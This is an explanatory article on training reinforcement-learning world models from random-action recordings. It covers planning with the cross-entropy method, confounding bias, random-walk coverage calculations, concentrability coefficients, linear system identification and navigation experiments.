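# Training World Models on Random Actions: What the Data Covers and What the Model Can Safely Predict

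## What is a world model, and why train one on random actions?

A world model is a learned function that predicts what happens next, given the current situation and an action. A machine can use it to test an action before taking it. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with systems that act, observe the consequences and act again. Its main uses are in robotics and games. Engineers often train world models offline, meaning on a fixed set of recordings with no new interaction. Recordings of a machine acting at random are the easiest to make, and some well-known world models were trained only on these.

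Suppose a robot arm is on a kitchen table with a mug of water within reach. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the mug, and the amount of water in it. The robot usually has only observations of the state, most often camera images, which can leave things out. For example, a camera at table height does not show the water. An action is one command, such as a velocity for the gripper over the next fifth of a second. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and an episode is one trajectory from start to reset, when somebody puts the mug back.

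A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A random policy draws each action by chance, regardless of the state or any goal. A failure state is one the robot must avoid, such as, in the kitchen, a mug on its side with water running off the table. Many systems also receive a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the usual notation: s for a state or observation, a for an action, r for a reward, and π for a policy. A world model is then a function f with ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where the hat marks a prediction and t counts time steps.

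### The training loop

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simpler versions of the loop. First, a machine acts, and a computer stores each camera image with the action that followed it. Nobody has to label any of this data as good or bad.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, most of which have nothing to do with the mug. A neural network, the encoder, compresses each image oₜ into a code zₜ, here a list of 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the code and the action and outputs a guess at the next code, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ). The encoder also compresses the image that actually came next in the recording, which gives the true code zₜ₊₁. The penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the true code, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and training gradually adjusts the networks to reduce its average over the recordings.

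When both networks learn together, the encoder can bring the penalty to zero by giving every image the same code, which makes the next code trivial to predict but the model useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this collapse with an extra term that forces the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) avoided it by first training the encoder so that a decoder could rebuild the image from the code, and only then training the predictor. Its predictor also outputs a probability distribution over next codes instead of a single guess, which suits environments where the same action can have different outcomes.

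That penalty is an average over the recordings, so each state-action pair is weighted by how often it occurs. These frequencies are the data distribution. A pair that makes up half the recordings gets half the weight, and pairs that never occur have no effect on the average. A low training error therefore means the model predicts well for the pairs that are common in the recordings. These are predictions one step ahead, because during training the predictor always starts from the code of a real image.

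### Planning with the model

In use, the predictor must rely on its own predictions to look more than one step ahead. A computer feeds the predicted code back into the model with the next action, and repeats this for each further step. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. A planner searches action sequences for the one whose rollout has the best predicted outcome.

Most of the systems discussed here search with the cross-entropy method, or CEM, which is less forbidding than its name. Suppose the robot has a photograph of the mug standing on a coaster and should bring that scene about. With the settings that Maes and colleagues use for their block-pushing task, the search runs as follows:

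1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve.
2. Roll each sequence out in the world model.
3. Score each rollout by the squared distance between its last predicted code and the code of the goal photograph.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the smallest distance, and move and narrow the bell curve to fit them.
5. Draw 300 new sequences from the new curve and repeat, up to 30 times.

Each sequence is five model steps long, so one plan can take 45,000 predictions. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best sequence, and it gets harder to apply as the number of possible actions grows. But it only requires the model to predict what would happen if given actions were taken. Maes and colleagues report that a complete plan takes under a second.

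Errors accumulate along a rollout because each prediction builds on the last one, including its mistakes. The standard remedy is model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot carries out only the first part of its plan, takes a new image, and plans again. In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), replanning raised the success rate in a simulated maze from 80 to 98 percent. Replanning corrects drift, but it does little for a mug that has already tipped over, because the water has spilled by the time the new image arrives.

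The score in step 3 also contains nothing about spills. It compares only the end of the rollout with the goal, not how the mug got there. A designer who wants the planner to avoid failure has to include that in the score. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives an example from a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on the moon. The planner looks 25 steps ahead and adds up, at each step, 0.2 times the predicted reward minus 2.5 times the predicted probability that the episode ends, as it does in a crash. Later steps count slightly less. A predicted probability of 1 cancels 12.5 units of reward predicted for the same step. But this probability also comes from the world model, so where the model wrongly puts it near zero, the penalty is near zero too, whatever its weight.

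Engineers can also use a world model to train a policy on rollouts, then install only the policy on the robot. The main advantage is speed, because the robot no longer has to search at every step. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports an attempt to run CEM with a large video-generating world model on a four-legged robot that pushes a cube. Even with the search cut to a single round per action, real-time control required at least 16 H200 data-centre processors for 128 parallel rollouts, so the team trained a policy in the model instead.

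A policy trained in a world model is less flexible than a planner, because it must be retrained if its task changes, while a planner only needs a new goal photograph. In both cases an optimiser picks actions by their predicted outcomes, so the difference in safety is smaller than it seems. For a policy, this optimisation happens during training, and no new rollout checks the chosen action before the policy takes it.

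### Why random actions?

Collecting data with random actions requires no skilled operator, no reward and no decision about what the robot is for. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a random policy playing 10,000 episodes of a car-racing game, and did the same for a level of the shooting game Doom. The racing model received only images and actions, not the score. A model like that can in principle serve tasks that nobody had thought of when the data was recorded.

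The theoretical case for random actions concerns cause and effect. Suppose the person operating the kitchen robot knows when the mug is full, but the camera does not show the water. She moves the arm slowly when the mug is full and fast when it is empty. A world model trained on her recordings will wrongly predict that fast movements never spill anything, because every fast movement in the recordings was made with an empty mug. A planner that uses this model to save time would then swing a full mug across the table.

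Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, work through the same trap with bears. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability one half. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The model predicts reward from the actions alone and has no input for which bear turned up. What it learns about hugging depends on how often each bear was there when the recorded agent hugged:

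p(teddy | hug) = p(teddy) π(hug | teddy) / [p(teddy) π(hug | teddy) + p(grizzly) π(hug | grizzly)]

If the recorded agent hugged 95 percent of teddies and 5 percent of grizzlies, then 95 percent of the recorded hugs went to teddies, and the model predicts a reward of about 0.93 for going to the forest and hugging. The true average for someone who hugs whatever appears is 0.25. If the agent can instead stay at home for a sure 0.6, a planner using this model still chooses the forest.

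A random policy removes the cause of the error. When the chance of a hug is the same for both bears, π cancels from the formula, p(teddy | hug) returns to one half, and the model learns the correct value of 0.25. In the kitchen, a random policy is as likely to swing a full mug as an empty one, so spills follow fast movements at their true rate.

The bias appears only when the actor used information that the model lacks, so giving the model a water-level sensor would remove it just as well as random actions would. Rezende and colleagues prefer to repair the model rather than use state-blind actions as a general remedy, because in a complex environment such actions need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states.

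Expert recordings also rarely show mistakes, a gap that better sensors can't fix. A model trained only on good pushes has little basis for predicting what a bad one will do. *PlayWorld* (2026) identifies this problem in much robot data, which is costly to collect by hand and can lean towards a narrow set of behaviours. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) addresses it by mixing expert trajectories with small perturbations and a broad range of feasible actions, so that the model can learn what actions do.

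Recent work on real robot arms still trains on play without a goal, though "random" now has a somewhat looser meaning. Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) trained the world model in *WorldPlanner* on roughly four hours of what they call random play, in which a person steered a seven-jointed arm by remote control through unstructured, randomised contact with objects, with no task and no need to reset the scene. Training took about three days on one desktop graphics card. The team then used the model to search for ways to push a T-shaped block to the centre of a board, move chosen cubes, and bend a chain into a given shape.

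The planner uses a second network that learns which actions occur in the play data. A tree search combines short action sequences from this network, which keeps the rollouts close to what the world model trained on. A CEM controller then follows the plan on the arm, acting for 0.4 seconds between images. From 100 starting positions, the plans brought the block within 2.5 centimetres of its target in 69 percent of cases with a score learned from demonstration videos, and in 52 percent with a purely geometric score. Two policies that imitate human demonstrations succeeded in 49 and 32 percent of cases.

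Those figures may overstate how well the plans work, because Khorrambakht and colleagues used the world model itself as the simulator for this comparison. A plan that worked only because of a wrong prediction would count as a success. For the physical arm, they report example runs but no success rate. The training data also came from a person at the controls, not a random policy. People go for the objects because they are interesting, and they probably avoid damaging the equipment. Four hours of such play should therefore contain far more useful contact than four hours of random actions, and perhaps fewer accidents.

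Ha and Schmidhuber wrote that data from random actions sufficed because their tasks were relatively simple. In a difficult environment, an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned how to get there. A model can't make up for what its training data lacks, and its predictions may not show that anything is missing. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025), a model of a flexible robot arm, trained on data with no obstacles, predicted that the arm would pass straight through an obstacle.

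Gaps in the data matter more when a planner uses the model to choose actions. The plan distribution is how often each state-action pair occurs under the planner's chosen actions. It is expected to differ from the data distribution because planners aren't built to act randomly, and this difference is called distribution shift. Coverage is the extent to which the recordings contain the state-action pairs that matter for the later use. The kitchen arm's recordings come from random movements, mostly through empty air, but the planner now needs predictions about carrying a full mug along the edge of the table. Those predictions may be unreliable because the recordings probably contain few similar examples.

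## Where does random behaviour lead, and how often does it reach a rare state?

Random actions tend to cancel out. An arm that moves left as often as right stays near where it began, so its recordings contain a lot of data about nearby positions and very little about distant ones. For a simple enough robot, probability theory can be used to calculate exactly how often it reaches each position.

For example, consider a corridor of cells numbered from 0, with a wall next to cell 0 and a ledge somewhere further along. A robot starts every episode in cell 0. At each step it moves one cell left or right with equal probability, except in cell 0, where it can only step away from the wall. An episode lasts 50 steps, unless the robot reaches the ledge first and falls.

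### Why random motion is slow

Leave the wall out for a moment. Write Xᵢ for the i-th step, which is +1 for right and −1 for left, and Sₜ = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ for the position after t steps. The average position is 0, because left and right are equally likely. The average squared position is more informative:

E[Sₜ²] = Σᵢ E[Xᵢ²] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[XᵢXⱼ] = t + 0

Each of the t terms Xᵢ² equals 1, so they add up to t. The robot draws its steps independently, so the product of two different steps is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and averages to zero. The typical distance is the square root of the total, √t, or about 7 cells after 50 steps, so doubling it takes four times as many steps.

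The wall doesn't change this. In a walk without a wall, the distance from the start always goes from 0 to 1, and from anywhere else it goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. The robot beside the wall follows the same rules, so its cell number behaves like |Sₜ|.

On average, the robot needs k² steps to reach cell k for the first time. That's 400 steps for cell 20 and 1,600 for cell 40, while a planner that always steps right needs 20 and 40. In a 50-step episode, the random robot visits only about nine different cells on average, so it spends most of its time revisiting them. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, measured the same tendency in a simulated world 64 pixels wide, where random trajectories spanned about 10 pixels and more directed ones about 28.

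### How often the robot reaches the ledge

A random walk can occasionally go much farther than the typical distance of 7 cells. If the ledge is at cell 20 in the walk without a wall, counting only the walks that end at or beyond +20 misses those that reach +20 but end below it.

The reflection principle takes care of these. Take any walk that touches +20 and ends below it. From the moment it first touches +20, swap every later left step for a right step and every right for a left. The new walk is just as likely as the old one, and it ends as far above 20 as the old one ended below. Each walk has exactly one such mirror image, so the walks that touch 20 and end below it are as numerous as those that end above it. This gives

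P(touch 20) = P(S₅₀ = 20) + 2 × P(S₅₀ > 20)

A walk that ends exactly at 20 has 35 right steps and 15 left steps, which has probability C(50, 35)/2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0020. A walk that ends beyond 20 has at least 36 right steps, which has probability 0.0013. The probability of touching +20 at any point is therefore 0.0020 + 2 × 0.0013 = 0.0046. The robot beside the wall reaches cell 20 whenever the free walk touches either +20 or −20, so its probability is twice that, or 0.0092. This doesn't count any walk twice, because touching both would take at least 60 steps.

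So about 0.9 percent of episodes, or one in 109, reach a ledge at cell 20. For a ledge at cell 40, the same calculation covers episodes with at least 45 right steps out of 50, and it gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, or about five episodes in a billion. Doubling the distance makes the fall about two million times rarer.

Ten thousand episodes, the size of Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing set, would contain about 92 falls from the ledge at cell 20. With the ledge at cell 40, the chance of even one fall in all 10,000 episodes is about one in 21,000, although a planner can drive the robot to that ledge in 40 steps.

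### When the sequence has to be right

In the corridor, a wrong step sets the agent back only one cell. Other tasks require an exact sequence of actions. The standard example is the combination lock, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses to show how badly uniform random exploration can fail. In each state, one of two actions moves the system one state along a chain, and the other ends the attempt. A uniformly random policy therefore completes all H steps with probability 1/2ᴴ.

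If each of ten steps requires the right one of four actions, a random attempt has a 1 in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) chance of success. Ten thousand random attempts have about a 1 percent chance of including a success, and each additional step divides the success rate by four. Lifting the mug in the kitchen has the same structure, because the gripper has to open, line up with the handle, close and rise, in that order. An arm moving at random may do each of these things often, but it rarely does them in a row with the mug in the right place.

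Real tasks usually accept more than one sequence of actions, which makes random success much more likely. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a lock in which two of the four actions at each step allow the attempt to continue. A random policy succeeds with probability (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the lock. At a depth of ten that's one in 2,048, so 10,000 attempts would include about five successes. The probability still falls exponentially with depth, and at a depth of 30 it is about one in two billion.

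### Slopes, traps and moves that can't be undone

How far random behaviour gets depends on what happens after a wrong action. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, study a chain in which one action moves a step to the right and the other returns to the start. The average number of steps a random policy needs to reach the end grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the chain. With n = 20, it needs 2,097,150 steps on average, against 400 in the corridor. A planner crosses either in 20 steps, so the length of the shortest route is a poor predictor of how long a random policy will take.

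Liu and Brunskill also find that random exploration works well in worlds where, roughly, every move has an equally likely move that reverses it, such as a grid where a robot can step back the way it came. In such a world, no state's share of a very long random walk is exponentially small. They contrast this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where simple random exploration has done badly. The player explores rooms full of traps and goes back to the start after dying, which makes the game a chain with a return to the start.

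A weaker pull back can be nearly as effective at keeping random behaviour from a rare state. *Curious Explorer* also includes a chain where one of the four actions moves the agent forward and the other three move it back. Suppose the corridor robot had those odds, as if the floor sloped down to the wall. Each time it left the wall, its chance of reaching cell 20 before returning would be 2/(3²⁰ − 1), or about one in 1.7 billion. On a level floor, the chance is one in 20. In many physical systems, gravity, springs or friction have a similar effect.

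Some mistakes are permanent. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a combination lock in which an agent that leaves the right path can never get back to it. The same is true in the kitchen, where no arm movement puts spilled water back in the mug. One early spill rules out everything that requires a full mug until somebody resets the scene, so those events become rarer in the recordings. Footage of a wet table becomes very common, because the camera keeps filming until the episode ends.

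### What extends the reach

Engineers can make the robot reach the ledge much more often without giving it a goal. The table shows the share of episodes that reach the ledge when only one thing is changed at a time.

| How the robot collects data | Ledge at cell 20 | Ledge at cell 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at the wall, 50 steps, new direction each step | 0.9% | 5 in a billion |
| Episodes of 200 steps | 31% | 0.9% |
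| Keeps each direction for 5 steps | 45% | 2.3% |
| Starts in a random cell short of the ledge | 26% | 13% |

Under the square-root law, an episode needs four times as many steps to go twice as far. Longer episodes don't require more data in total, because you can run fewer of them. Half a million steps can be split into 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, which will almost certainly never reach cell 40, or 2,500 episodes of 200 steps, which will reach it about 23 times. Frequent resets therefore waste data when the interesting states are far from the start. But longer episodes don't help if the agent is a robot that usually falls over in the first second.

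Random starting states help the most with reaching the distant ledge, because some episodes now begin next to it. Liu and Brunskill give this as a reason why Pong and Enduro are easier than Montezuma's Revenge. All three games restart the player, but Pong and Enduro do so at points spread more evenly over the game. Random starts are very easy to set up in a simulator. With a real robot, somebody has to place it near the ledge, which requires knowing that the ledge is there. Some states are also hard to set up by hand, such as a car in the middle of a skid.

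Keeping a direction for several steps takes the robot farther because the steps within a run add up instead of cancelling, though the robot is still equally likely to go either way. If it holds each choice for k steps, its typical distance after t steps is √(kt), which is 16 cells instead of 7 for k = 5. Momentum has a similar effect without any change to the policy, because a heavy cart keeps rolling after a push.

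Engineers usually get this persistence from correlated noise, in which each random action resembles the one before. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy et al., 2022) compared two kinds of noise in 14,400 training runs on six simulated control tasks. Gaussian noise draws a fresh value at every step. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise starts from the previous value, pulls it slightly towards zero and adds a small random change, so it drifts. The paper measured coverage by how closely the visited states matched an even spread over the state space. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise gave better coverage in five of the six tasks.

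The Mountain-Car task shows why this can be decisive. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. It has to swing back and forth to build up speed, but independent random pushes mostly cancel out. A random policy's average score is a poor measure of which states it has visited. Purely random policies earned almost the same average score with the two kinds of noise, −30.2 and −30.4, but the learning algorithms solved the task when they explored with drifting noise and failed with Gaussian noise.

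It's less clear how much correlation is best. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) recommends pink noise, which is halfway between white noise and red noise. White noise has no correlation between steps, and red noise is strongly correlated. Pink noise outperformed both white and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise over a wide range of tasks, but Eberhard and colleagues point out that white noise is the default in several popular algorithms. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends a setting between white and pink for a different learning algorithm.

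These studies mainly test which noise helps to train a good policy. Hollenstein and colleagues found that wider coverage went with worse learned policies in most of their tasks. A policy learner has limited use for data far from good behaviour, but a world model that has to predict accidents needs some of it. Correlated noise doesn't help with an arbitrary combination lock either. Holding each action for five steps leaves only 16 of the roughly one million ten-step sequences, so the lock never opens unless its code is one of them. Methods that deliberately seek out new states can go further than any of these adjustments.

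### Random walks in planning puzzles

Research on language models directly shows what random data leaves out. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters to write plans for two kinds of puzzle. In Blocksworld, a plan restacks blocks one at a time to build a given tower. In Logistics, a plan moves packages between cities by plane. The model reads the starting state and the goal, then writes the whole list of actions without a separate planner.

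The team made training plans in three ways. The first used a conventional solver, which produced efficient plans. The second was a random walk, which took a random permitted action at each step and used its final state as the goal. These walks repeatedly returned to earlier states, so among walks of up to 11 steps, the number of distinct states was 80 percent of the plan's length in the median case and 40 percent in the worst. The third was a random walk that could not revisit a state.

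Models trained on any of the three kinds of data solved at least 97 percent of new puzzles of a familiar size. To test whether the models had also learned the rules, the team stopped each one partway through a plan and checked whether it rated every permitted next action as more likely than every forbidden one. In Blocksworld, the model trained on plain random walks did so in 80 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the model trained on walks that never doubled back and 9 percent for the one trained on efficient plans. Random walks eventually include all the legal moves from a state, not just the one good move that an efficient plan shows.

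The models ranked differently on larger puzzles. The training puzzles had three to five blocks. On puzzles with six, the model trained on plain random walks reached none of its goals, while the model trained on walks without repeats reached 53 percent and the one trained on efficient plans reached 59 percent. Yet 72 percent of the first model's plans contained only legal moves, a higher share than for either of the other models.

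Emami and colleagues think this may be because plain random walks differ most from the plans that the larger puzzles require. That fits the corridor, where the robot learns about the first few cells but not the far end. The comparison is imperfect, though, because their random walks chose only among legal actions, so the data contained no failed moves. Avoiding repeats also changed two things at once, making the walk travel further and hiding some legal moves from the model.

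### Clumsy failures and competent ones

Random data contains many clumsy failures, which are close to the starting state and result from almost any careless behaviour. If the ledge were at cell 3, the chance of the robot staying clear of it for 50 steps would be (3/4)²⁴, or about 0.1 percent, so 99.9 percent of episodes would end in a fall. An arm that swings at random next to a full mug will also soon knock it over.

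Some failures can happen only after a run of good actions. A car has to stay on the road while it accelerates before it can crash at high speed, and an arm has to grasp a mug and lift it before it can drop it from a height. If the grasp takes ten steps, and only one of four actions is correct at each step, at most one random attempt in a million will reach the point where the arm could drop the mug, however easily the mug slips.

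Hollenstein and colleagues provide some evidence that random actions produce many clumsy failures. Drifting noise covered less than Gaussian noise in only one task, Hopper, where it was more likely to topple the simulated one-legged robot. Increasing the noise widened coverage in most tasks but slightly narrowed it in Hopper. When a robot falls straight away, its data consists mostly of falls. The scarcity of competent failures is an inference from the lock calculation, and how scarce they are will depend on how many action sequences lead to the accident.

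The number of failures in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its value for safety. Ten thousand recordings of a robot toppling from a standstill may include no falls at a run. A capable planner avoids most clumsy failures because the model was trained on many of them, and its remaining accidents are likely to happen during skilled movement, such as running.

### Measuring the mismatch

The coverage coefficient puts a number on the gap between what a plan needs and what the recordings contain. Researchers also call it the concentrability coefficient. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy visits the pair to how often the data contains it:

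C = max over (s, a) of [plan frequency of (s, a) / data frequency of (s, a)]

Suppose a lock has three steps and two actions at each step. One action is right, and the other leads to a dead end, where the robot waits for the rest of the episode. A successful plan takes each of the three right actions once, so each makes up a third of its steps. A random policy takes the first right action in half of its episodes, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth.

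| Right action | Share of the plan's steps | Share of the recorded steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/12 | 4 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/24 | 8 |

The coefficient is 8, the largest ratio. For the lock with four actions and ten steps, it's 4¹⁰, about a million. Good coverage of the early steps doesn't make up for poor coverage of the last one, because the coefficient is the maximum ratio, not the average.

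For a plan that drives straight off the ledge in the corridor, the rarest pair is the last one, a step to the right from the cell just before the drop. With the ledge at cell 20, this pair makes up one in 20 of the plan's steps and about one in 5,400 of the recorded steps, so the coefficient is about 270. With the ledge at cell 40, it is about 270 million. These figures assume unlimited random data. A collection of 10,000 episodes with the ledge at cell 40 would almost certainly not contain the last step, which would make the coefficient infinite.

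The coefficient C determines how much data is enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues for worlds with a finite number of states. If C is finite for the best policy, a number of samples proportional to |S|H²C/ε² is enough to find a policy within ε of the best, where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. If C is infinite, no method can guarantee anything better than the policy that made the recordings, which is a weak guarantee when that policy was random. C equals 1 when the recordings come from the best policy, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that imitating such data may be enough.

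*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes coverage of the best policy from coverage of every policy, which is a much stronger requirement. A world model for tasks that haven't been chosen yet needs something closer to coverage of every policy. This broader coverage also matters for safety. The best policy never goes over the ledge, so its coefficient can be small even if the recordings contain no falls. But a planner that searches the model will evaluate routes over the ledge, and it needs correct predictions to reject them.

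In practice, nobody can calculate the coefficient for the best policy exactly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy is unknown before learning, so engineers have to rely on estimates. The coefficient also treats every state-action pair separately, which is too strict for a neural network. A step to the right has the same effect in cell 30 as in cell 5, so a network may well predict it correctly without having seen cell 30. The ledge is harder to predict because nothing in the first 20 cells looks like a drop.

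## When is random data enough?

Random data is enough when the rules a model can learn from it near the starting state also hold wherever the planner will use the model. Control engineers have proved this for linear systems, where a short run of random actions can provide enough data to predict how the system will respond to any other actions.

### Linear systems

In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action, which gives

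xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart, and the action u is a list of m numbers, such as the force of the cart's motor. The weights in A describe how the state changes on its own, the weights in B describe what the action adds, and w is random noise. The weights never change, so a world model of the cart only has to learn six numbers, four in A and two in B.

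The smallest case has one state variable, one action and no noise. Suppose the true rule is xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.5uₜ, but the engineer doesn't know the two weights, a and b. The system starts at x = 1. A random action of 1 takes it to 1.4, and a second random action of −1 takes it to 0.76. That gives two equations:

a + b = 1.4

1.4a − b = 0.76

Adding the equations gives 2.4a = 2.16, so a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. The recordings only cover states between 0.76 and 1.4, but the model correctly predicts that a state of 1,000 with no action will be followed by a state of 900.

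Less varied actions can leave the weights undetermined. If a controller had always chosen u = −x, every recorded step would have followed xₜ₊₁ = 0.4xₜ. The true weights fit this data, but so do a = 0.4 and b = 0, which would mean that actions have no effect. More recordings from the same controller wouldn't rule out the wrong weights, but adding a little random noise to its commands would.

Engineers call a sufficiently varied input sequence persistently exciting. De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, give the definition, which comes from earlier work by Willems and coauthors. Write out the inputs in L rows, each shifted one step from the row above. For three inputs and L = 2, the rows are

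u₀ u₁

u₁ u₂

The sequence is persistently exciting of order L if no row is a weighted sum of the others. (With several inputs per step, each row becomes a block of rows.) The constant sequence 1, 1, 1 fails at order 2 because both rows are the same. The sequence 1, −1, 1 also fails, because the second row is the first with its signs flipped, but 1, −1, −1 passes. Random numbers from a continuous range pass with probability 1 once there are enough of them, since only an exact coincidence could make one row a weighted sum of the rest.

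The main theorem applies to systems that the inputs can steer to any state. If there is no noise and the inputs are persistently exciting of order n + 1, ordinary least squares recovers A and B exactly. This takes at least (m + 1)n + m steps. De Persis and Tesi simulated an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, for which the minimum is 14 steps. Applying 15 random values to each input gave them enough data to compute a controller that stabilised the reactor.

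*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) summarises theory showing that, without noise, a single persistently exciting trajectory captures all the behaviour of a linear system. For systems with one input and one output, *A note on input signal generators* (2026) states that inputs with an order below L can't provide full information about trajectories of length L, whatever the starting state.

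With noise, the engineer gets estimates instead of exact weights. Random inputs are still a good choice. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) reports that with random inputs, least squares converges at the best possible rate for linear systems. But small errors in the weights cause larger prediction errors far from the data. If the estimate of a is 0.901 instead of 0.9, the prediction is off by 0.001 at x = 1 and by 1 at x = 1,000. Rollouts can magnify the error further. If an unstable system grows by 10 percent per step and the model's estimate is 11 percent, the predicted state will be 57 percent too high after 50 steps.

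These results hold only while the system stays linear. It stops being linear when a motor reaches its maximum force, a cart hits a wall, or a mug leans far enough to tip over. Many machines are close to linear over a small range of states, and random actions tend to keep them within that range. A linear model can therefore fit random recordings almost perfectly even though the machine behaves quite differently slightly outside that range.

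### Local rules and visited places

Some nonlinear systems are almost as easy to learn. Suppose the next state is a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action, called features, so the engineer has to estimate only the weights. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (2024) finds that random inputs are enough, under certain conditions, if the features are analytic. An analytic function, such as a sine or a polynomial, is so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. With features that aren't smooth, random inputs may not explore enough.

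Suppose a cart starts at x = 0 on a track with a spring bumper at x = 20 metres. The bumper exerts no force until the cart touches it, then pushes back in proportion to x − 20. If the recordings cover only the first 7 metres, the bumper's force is zero at every step, so a soft spring and a stiff one fit the data equally well. A smooth force such as e^(x−20) is never exactly zero, so even recordings from 7 metres contain some information about it. In practice this may not help much, because the force at 7 metres is about two millionths of its strength at 20 metres, and noise would hide it in any dataset of ordinary size.

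In *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020) argue that many interesting systems can only be identified with carefully chosen inputs. Their method plans a trajectory, follows it and re-estimates the system from all the data so far, repeating these steps until it has explored every direction in feature space. The method assumes that the engineer knows the features, so its guarantees don't apply to a neural network, which has to learn its features from the recordings.

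The theory still suggests that random data doesn't need to cover every place if it covers every local rule, meaning every way the next state can depend on what is nearby. The corridor has three such rules, for open floor, the wall and the ledge. Suppose the ledge is at cell 40 and a plan goes to cell 39 and stops. If each cell is counted separately, the coverage coefficient for this plan is over 100 million, because random episodes almost never include the last step. If all steps to the right on open floor are counted together, they make up nearly all of the plan and about 44 percent of the recordings, so the coefficient is only a little over 2.

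The model must be able to use this similarity. A lookup table with one entry per cell can't transfer anything from cell 5 to cell 30, however much data it has. The observations must also show which rule applies. If the ledge looks like open floor in the camera image, a model that generalises well will confidently predict that stepping over the edge is safe.

### Two rooms and a door

Sobal and colleagues compared how well six methods learn from recordings without rewards, using 23 datasets they made in two simulated navigation worlds. One method, Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), is a world model with a planner. Four are goal-conditioned methods, which learn a policy that takes the goal as an input. The sixth, HILP, learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction within it.

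The first world is a 64-by-64-pixel square with two rooms and one door between them. The agent has 200 steps to reach a random goal in the other room. The standard dataset contains 3 million steps in episodes of 91 steps. In the directed version, the agent picks a heading and roughly keeps to it. In the random version, it picks a new heading at every step, so it covers much less ground.

When Sobal and colleagues replaced directed trajectories with random ones, PLDM and HILP held up much better than the goal-conditioned methods. They think this is because goal-conditioned methods train on a start and a goal from the same trajectory. In random data these are always close together, so the policy never trains on distant goals. PLDM only has to learn what each step does, which it can learn as well from random steps as from directed ones.

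An experiment with shorter episodes, of 16 steps each, supports this explanation. Getting from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, so no single episode can show the whole route. The goal-conditioned methods failed, even though the total amount of data was about the same. PLDM and HILP could still combine what they had learned from separate episodes.

Random starting positions provide much of the coverage here. Three million steps make about 33,000 episodes, each starting at a random place in a world of 4,096 pixels, which is about eight starts per pixel. A random trajectory spans only about 10 pixels, but this hardly matters when so many others begin nearby. The results therefore provide little evidence about a robot that always starts in the same place, like the one in the corridor.

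The team also tested what happens when a specific part of the world is missing from the data. In the standard dataset, about 35 percent of trajectories go through the door. The team made another dataset of the same size in which none do. These trajectories were directed, so the experiment separates the effect of missing door crossings from the effect of random actions.

| Method | Success with door crossings | Success without |
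|---|---|---|
| PLDM (world model and planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Four goal-conditioned methods | 86.0–96.4% | 8.4–26.3% |

PLDM's advantage is robustness to poor data, but with good data it had the lowest success rate of the six methods. Its success rate fell by more than half when the training data contained no door crossings. Those recordings showed open floor and solid wall, but never an agent moving through a gap in the wall.

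HILP generalised in the right way and scored perfectly using the same recordings, so the missing door isn't the whole explanation. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the structure of HILP's code lets it join trajectories from the two rooms. But its success also depended on luck, because the door happened to be passable. If the gap had hidden a drop, the recordings would have been the same, and a method that crosses without having seen a crossing would probably have fallen.

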